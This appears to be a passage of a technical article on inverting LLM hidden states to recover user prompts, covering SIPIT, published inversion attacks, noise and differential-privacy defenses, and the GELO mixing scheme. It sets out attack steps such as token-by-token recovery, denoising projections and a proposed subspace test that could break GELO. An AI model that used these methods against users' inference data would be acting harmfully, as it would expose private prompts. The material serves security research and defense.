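Different states could still be too close to distinguish in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of states in six models and found no two that coincided. In the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, even the closest pairs were much further apart than the study's threshold of 0.000001. Coarse rounding can make different states identical, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

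The theorem applies only to inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers aren't invertible for arbitrary input vectors. RMSNorm, for example, discards the length of its input.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer:

1. Try possible first tokens until one produces the observed state at the first position.
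2. Keep that token and try possible second tokens until one produces the observed state at the second position.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

This works because the state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes at most 3.2 million trials, although there are about 10^450 possible prompts of that length. SIPIT needs the states at every position. The last state alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

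### How much text do attacks recover?

In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), Qu, Zhou and colleagues recovered 88.4% of tokens from hidden states taken after 60 of Llama-65B's 80 layers. The best earlier method they tested recovered 22.8%. The prompts were 150 airline reviews, and a token counted as correct only if it was in the right position.

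The attack first searches for input vectors that would produce the observed states. Many meaningless inputs nearly produce those states, so it adds a penalty for input vectors that are far from every token's embedding. It then chooses the tokens one at a time. At each position, it tries the ten tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the input vector found there and the ten to which a smaller language model assigns the highest probability, and keeps the one that best reproduces the observed state.

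| | Choosing the nearest embedding | Comparing hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With the penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Both steps improve accuracy a lot, and both use knowledge about possible tokens rather than about the geometry of hidden states.

An attack with high token accuracy can still get important details wrong. The attack recovered only 66% of names and other key terms in full. In one review, it returned flight "pp250" instead of JP650 and lost part of the date, but recovered nearly all of the later sentences.

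*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar attack for deep layers. The attack builds each unknown input embedding from 4,096 basis vectors instead of choosing among more than 120,000 tokens. This reduces the number of unknowns, but the reduction doesn't depend on a low PR, because the basis spans all 4,096 dimensions. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the recovered and original tokens.

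| Model | Layer | Text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 of 32 | 479 short instructions | 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | the same | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24 of 32 | the same | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | the same | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 of 32 | one medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | 86.9 |

Even at the last layer, the attack recovered about 4% of the short instructions exactly. The dip at layer 16 may come from the optimisation rather than a loss of information, since all the information in layer 24 passes through layer 16.

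Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate hidden states back into text. This attack doesn't need the target model's weights, but it works much better on text that resembles the separate model's training data. Against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its F1 score was 90.8 on questions about mental health and 60.4 on coding problems.

Two of their experiments suggest that lengths matter little. Their attack sometimes found input vectors that were longer than real embeddings, so they tried a penalty that kept the two distributions similar. With the Llama 3 8B model, this raised F1 by 2 to 5 points at a high learning rate and lowered it by 2 to 4 points at a low one. They also tried comparing hidden states by cosine similarity, which ignores length. This gave the best results on long prompts in Llama 3, so an attack can do well without using the lengths of hidden states.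 In Qwen2.5-Coder, it made almost no difference.

### Can noise hide the text?

Adding random noise to hidden states protects them less than the size of the noise suggests. Qu and colleagues had each participant add Gaussian noise to the states before passing them on. The attack still recovered 87.7% of tokens when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, and 79.5% when the standard deviation was 1. The larger noise also raised perplexity to 14.2, so it damaged the generated text more than it hindered the attack.

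Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 8,192 dimensions has a length of about 90. But suppose an attacker has to decide which of two candidate tokens produced a state, and the two tokens' states are 10 apart. Only the noise along the line between them affects the comparison. It causes a mistake if it exceeds 5 in the direction of the wrong token's state, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10 million. Even with 32,000 candidates, all at least 10 from the right one, the chance of a mistake is below 1%.

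A low PR suggests another way to remove noise. If the noise has variance σ² in each of d dimensions, projecting the noisy state onto k of them keeps only k/d of the noise energy on average. For k = 123 and d = 4,096, that is 3%. The projection also discards whatever part of the state lies in the other dimensions. For states with mean zero and variances λ_i, the average squared error from keeping the leading k components is

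$$k\sigma^2+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$$

The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the lost signal. Keeping a component reduces the error only if its variance exceeds σ², so the best cutoff depends on the noise, not the PR. The table shows this for d = 4,096 and a variance of 1/i for component i, which gives a PR of 48. The noise has the same total variance as the states, and the errors are percentages of that total.

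| Method | Noise left | Signal lost | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Keep 48 components | 1% | 50% | 51% |
| Keep 460 components | 11% | 25% | 36% |
| Multiply each component by λ_i/(λ_i + σ²) | – | – | 26% |

The last method keeps every component but shrinks the noisiest ones most. An attacker with an open model could estimate the variances by running the model on other text. Smaller errors don't guarantee better text recovery, though, because the discarded components may be the ones that distinguish two tokens.

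Qu and colleagues didn't test a projection. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues' optimisation attack failed under the least noise they tried, and they left denoising to future work. The closest measured case is Luo and colleagues' generative model, which denoised hidden states without much harm to Llama 8B's predictions. This suggests a learned denoiser could help an attacker, although they didn't try to recover text.

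The translation attack of Dong and colleagues was less sensitive to noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the input embeddings lowered Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to below 40%, but barely affected the attack. Noise of 0.05 or more stopped the attack, but also lowered the model's accuracy to chance. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero, was no better as a defense. When it had lowered the model's accuracy nearly to chance, the recovered text still had a semantic similarity above 70 out of 100. A score that high does not necessarily mean the text was recovered accurately, since another of their tests gave a similarity of 75 but an F1 of only 29.

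Large coordinates make formal privacy guarantees harder to achieve. Differential privacy adds noise in proportion to the largest possible change in the hidden state, so that changing the input can alter the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Dong and colleagues limited each coordinate to a magnitude of 200 or 500, the range of the largest values they observed. Those values were probably massive activations, so a few coordinates determined how much noise all the others received. At a limit of 200 and an ε of 5,000, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee, the model lost a little accuracy and the attack worked as well as before.

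### How GELO mixes hidden states

GELO takes a different approach, with a disturbance that the user's side can remove exactly. It relies on a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps its memory secret even from the operator of the machine. Such hardware is in short supply, so GELO sends the largest multiplications in the attention blocks to ordinary processors:

1. The trusted hardware holds the hidden states of n tokens as the rows of a matrix H with d columns.
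2. It draws a new random invertible n × n matrix A and computes U = AH, so that every row of U is a mixture of all the tokens.
3. The untrusted processor receives U and multiplies it by a weight matrix W of the model.
4. The trusted hardware multiplies the result by the inverse of A, which gives the correct answer:

$$A^{-1}(AHW)=HW$$

The trusted hardware never reuses A. It also runs the first few layers and the last one entirely by itself, and combines tokens from several users in each batch.

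With Llama 2 7B, the most likely next token stayed the same in every case at 32-bit precision, and in 98.8% of cases in the 16-bit format bfloat16. The mixing added 20% to 33% to computing time for batches of up to 4,096 rows. A complete prototype processed only 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 without GELO, mainly because its communication code wasn't optimised. Cryptographic methods with provable guarantees typically make the computation over 100 times slower, according to Belikov and Fedotov.

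### What mixing leaves unchanged

An earlier approach hides a vector by shuffling its coordinates, but an attacker can compare the shuffled vector with candidates by sorting both. For example, (0.7, 0.3, −1.2) and (−1.2, 0.7, 0.3) give the same list when sorted. The attacker therefore doesn't have to try every possible order, of which a vector with 768 coordinates has 768!, or about 10^1,884. *CENTAUR* (2024) uses that number as part of its argument that such a shuffle is hard to break. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a published attack that uses sorting to remove one secret permutation and then matches neighbours to find another. It also warns that attackers can exploit any property that an obfuscation leaves unchanged.

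GELO's mixing leaves something unchanged too. If A is orthogonal, then AᵀA is the identity matrix, and the untrusted processor can compute

$$U^\top U=H^\top A^\top A H=H^\top H$$

An orthogonal A is attractive because its inverse is its transpose and it doesn't amplify rounding errors. But it leaves HᵀH unchanged, and HᵀH contains the sums of squares and products of all the coordinates. The attacker therefore learns the batch's uncentred spectrum, uncentred PR and principal subspace.

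It is less clear how much this reveals about the text. An attacker with the public weights can estimate a layer's usual principal subspace from any similar text, so most of that subspace is not private. The private part is how this batch differs from others.

Belikov and Fedotov propose two remedies. The first uses a general invertible A, which hides HᵀH but is slower to invert and can amplify rounding errors. The second keeps A orthogonal and pads the batch with secret random rows S, so the attacker sees only the sum HᵀH + SᵀS.

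### Does a PR of 123 shrink the problem?

Belikov and Fedotov argue that an attacker can project U onto the leading 123 or so directions and then solve a 123 × 123 separation problem instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 one. Neither size is right, because A mixes tokens and not coordinates. Let V be a matrix whose columns are the 123 leading directions. The projection gives

$$UV=A(HV)$$

A is still n × n. With 256 tokens, the attacker still has to separate 256 mixed signals, before and after the projection.

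The projection can make the task harder. Blind source separation treats each token as an unknown signal and the 4,096 coordinates as measurements of those signals. After the projection, only 123 measurements remain for 256 signals, and a linear method can't separate more signals than it has measurements. The other directions can also still have variance when the PR is 123.

Their own attack typically keeps n − k − 1 directions, where n is the number of tokens and k is the number the attacker already knows. One direction is lost because they subtract the batch mean. With 256 tokens and none known, the attack keeps 255 directions, so it doesn't reduce the problem to 123 dimensions. None of their experiments compares an attack that uses the PR or the lengths with one that doesn't.

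### How much do known lengths add?

With only two tokens, knowing the lengths can be enough to undo the mixing. Suppose the hidden states are (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2), both of length 3, and an orthogonal matrix turns them into their sum and difference divided by √2. The mixed rows are (2.83, 2.12, 2.12) and (0, 0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles and have squared lengths of 17 and 1. The attacker looks for combinations of the two with squared length 9:

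$$17\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=9$$

The solutions are φ = ±45° and ±135°, which give exactly the two original states and their negatives.

This stops working as the batch grows. An n × n orthogonal matrix has n(n − 1)/2 unknowns, while n known lengths give only n equations. One of these is redundant, because orthogonal mixing preserves the sum of the squared lengths.

| Tokens | Unknowns | Independent equations from lengths |
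|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 256 | 32,640 | 255 |

The attacker also knows the lengths only approximately, since those in Llama 2 varied by about 4%. If the states all had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the equations would not rule out any orthogonal mixture of them, because every such mixture would have the same lengths. Lengths help even less if A can be any invertible matrix, because it then has n² unknowns.

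Neither counting equations nor counting permutations proves that the mixing is secure, because an attacker may know other things about hidden states that narrow down the possibilities much faster.

### Separating the tokens statistically

Mixing independent signals usually makes them look more Gaussian, so independent component analysis (ICA) searches for combinations of the mixed rows whose values are as far from Gaussian as possible. Hidden states aren't independent signals, but they often have a few unusually large coordinates, which could help ICA.

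Without padding, or with padding rows about as long as real states, ICA recovered vectors whose median cosine similarity with the true states was 0.42 to 0.53. In batches of at least 256 rows with this weak padding, however, the 95th percentile was 0.97 to 0.99, so ICA recovered about one state in twenty almost exactly.

Longer padding vectors stopped this. When Belikov and Fedotov made 5% of the rows random vectors ten times as long as the average state, the 95th percentile of the cosines fell below 0.28. They don't give a chance level, but if unrelated vectors had a PR of 123, their cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best match among 256 would then be about 0.27, so the results with strong padding are about as good as guessing.

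Another experiment tested an attacker who already knows some of the tokens. The attack estimates how A mixed the known states, removes their contribution and runs ICA on the rest. Knowing more tokens generally made the recovery worse. The 95th percentile fell from 0.34 with no known tokens to between 0.19 and 0.23 with 100, and rose to about 0.4 only with 240. The starting value of 0.34 is much lower than the 0.97 to 0.99 in the previous experiment, perhaps because the padding or selection of tokens differed.

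This is weaker evidence for GELO than it seems, because the attack estimates something it could calculate exactly. Each true state **h** is a combination of the rows of U, whose coefficients are one row **b** of the inverse of A. If the rows of U are independent, as they normally are when n is below d, the equation **h** = **b**U has only one solution, so each known state reveals a row of the inverse exactly. If A is also orthogonal, the attacker can then remove that token completely without disturbing the others. With 100 of 256 tokens known, this reduces the unknowns in A from 32,640 to 12,090. The published attack instead uses a regression, which confuses known tokens with unknown ones when their hidden states point in similar directions, as they often do.

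A second measure is the relative error in the dot products between recovered states, compared with the true ones. Without known tokens or padding, the error was 1.414, and with 10 to 20 known tokens it was 0.78 to 0.87. Guessing zero for every dot product would give an error of 1, so even the lower errors are only slightly better than knowing nothing. With strong padding, the error rose to 64.6, which means the recovered dot products were more than 60 times too large overall. An attacker who knew that real states have lengths of about 24 could correct the scale and greatly reduce this error without recovering any text.

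### Detecting texts with a trained network

Padding that defeats ICA doesn't always hide which texts are in a batch. Belikov and Fedotov trained a transformer with about 60 million parameters to read the mixed rows and pick out the source texts from a list of candidates. They ran the test once with candidate embeddings from a Llama 2 model and once with embeddings from a Qwen model. The table gives the share of probability the transformer assigned to the right texts on held-out data. Guessing would give 0.0625.

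| Padding | Llama 2 embeddings | Qwen embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, like hidden states, ordinary length | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 5%, Gaussian, 5 times as long | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5%, like hidden states, 5 times as long | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5%, Gaussian, 10 times as long | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 5%, like hidden states, 10 times as long | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 1–14%, like hidden states, 5 to 30 times as long | 0.07 | 0.54 |

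In the fourth row, the Gaussian padding had the same amount and length as the padding that reduced ICA to guessing, but the network still did six to eight times better than chance. In the last row, the padding hid the texts almost completely in one version of the test and hardly at all in the other. A low score by one attacker therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

The geometry of hidden states may help the defender. Belikov and Fedotov tested padding made of what they call "manifold" vectors, presumably because the vectors imitate the distribution of real states. This padding worked better than Gaussian padding of the same length in all four comparisons. Gaussian vectors spread their length evenly over 4,096 dimensions, so they add little along the directions where real states vary most.

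In a harder test, a network had to recover individual hidden states. The score is the probability it assigned to the right state, and chance is about 0.065.

| Number of texts | Tokens from each text | Padding | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | none | 0.44 |
| 4 | 64 | 5%, Gaussian, 5 times as long | 0.27 and 0.41 |
| 4–8 | 32–64 | none | 0.22 |
| 8–16 | 16–32 | none | 0.15 |
| 16–32 | 8–16 | none | 0.11 |
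| 32–64 | 4–8 | none | 0.07 |

The two values in the second row come from different training settings. Mixing many texts provided most of the protection, since it lowered the score to about chance even without padding. Tokens from the same text have related hidden states, and the network seems to use those relationships. Training also included a penalty for recovering states with the wrong average length, but Belikov and Fedotov don't report results without it.

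The GELO paper acknowledges that it offers no cryptographic proof. The case for GELO rests on the failure of these particular attacks and the argument that many different pairs of A and H produce the same U.

### Checking a guess against the mixed states

That argument assumes H could be any matrix, but its rows must be hidden states that the model produces from text. This matters because, for any invertible A, orthogonal or not, each row of U is a linear combination of the rows of H and vice versa, so U and H have the same row space.

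An attacker with the public weights can use this to test a guess. They run the model on the guessed text, take the hidden state at the same layer, and check whether it lies in the subspace spanned by U. A true state lies inside the subspace, apart from rounding errors. With 256 rows in 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has about 94% of its squared length outside it. In principle, the attacker could recover a prompt by guessing one token at a time, as SIPIT does, without finding A.

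A low PR makes this test less sensitive because the subspace contains most of the directions where hidden states vary most, so more of a wrong guess lies inside it. If the variances fall as 1/i, an unrelated Gaussian state would still have about 47% of its variance outside the subspace. The states for two possible next tokens in the same context are more alike, so the differences outside the subspace would be smaller. Padding adds only a few dimensions to the subspace. Rounding could hide small differences, but only to a limited extent, because the trusted hardware has to recover accurate results from the same mixed rows.

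The attacker could also check the same guess at several layers. Belikov and Fedotov argue that collecting more batches doesn't help, because each has a new A. Their argument assumes that the hidden states in different batches are independent, but a single prompt's hidden states at every layer depend on the same text.

The experiments don't include this test, so it isn't clear how well it would work at 16-bit precision or with text that is hard to guess. It would fail for batches with at least 4,096 linearly independent rows, because these span the whole space and every guess would pass. In the timing test, GELO made a batch of 4,096 rows take 33% longer and a batch of 8,192 rows take 50% longer.
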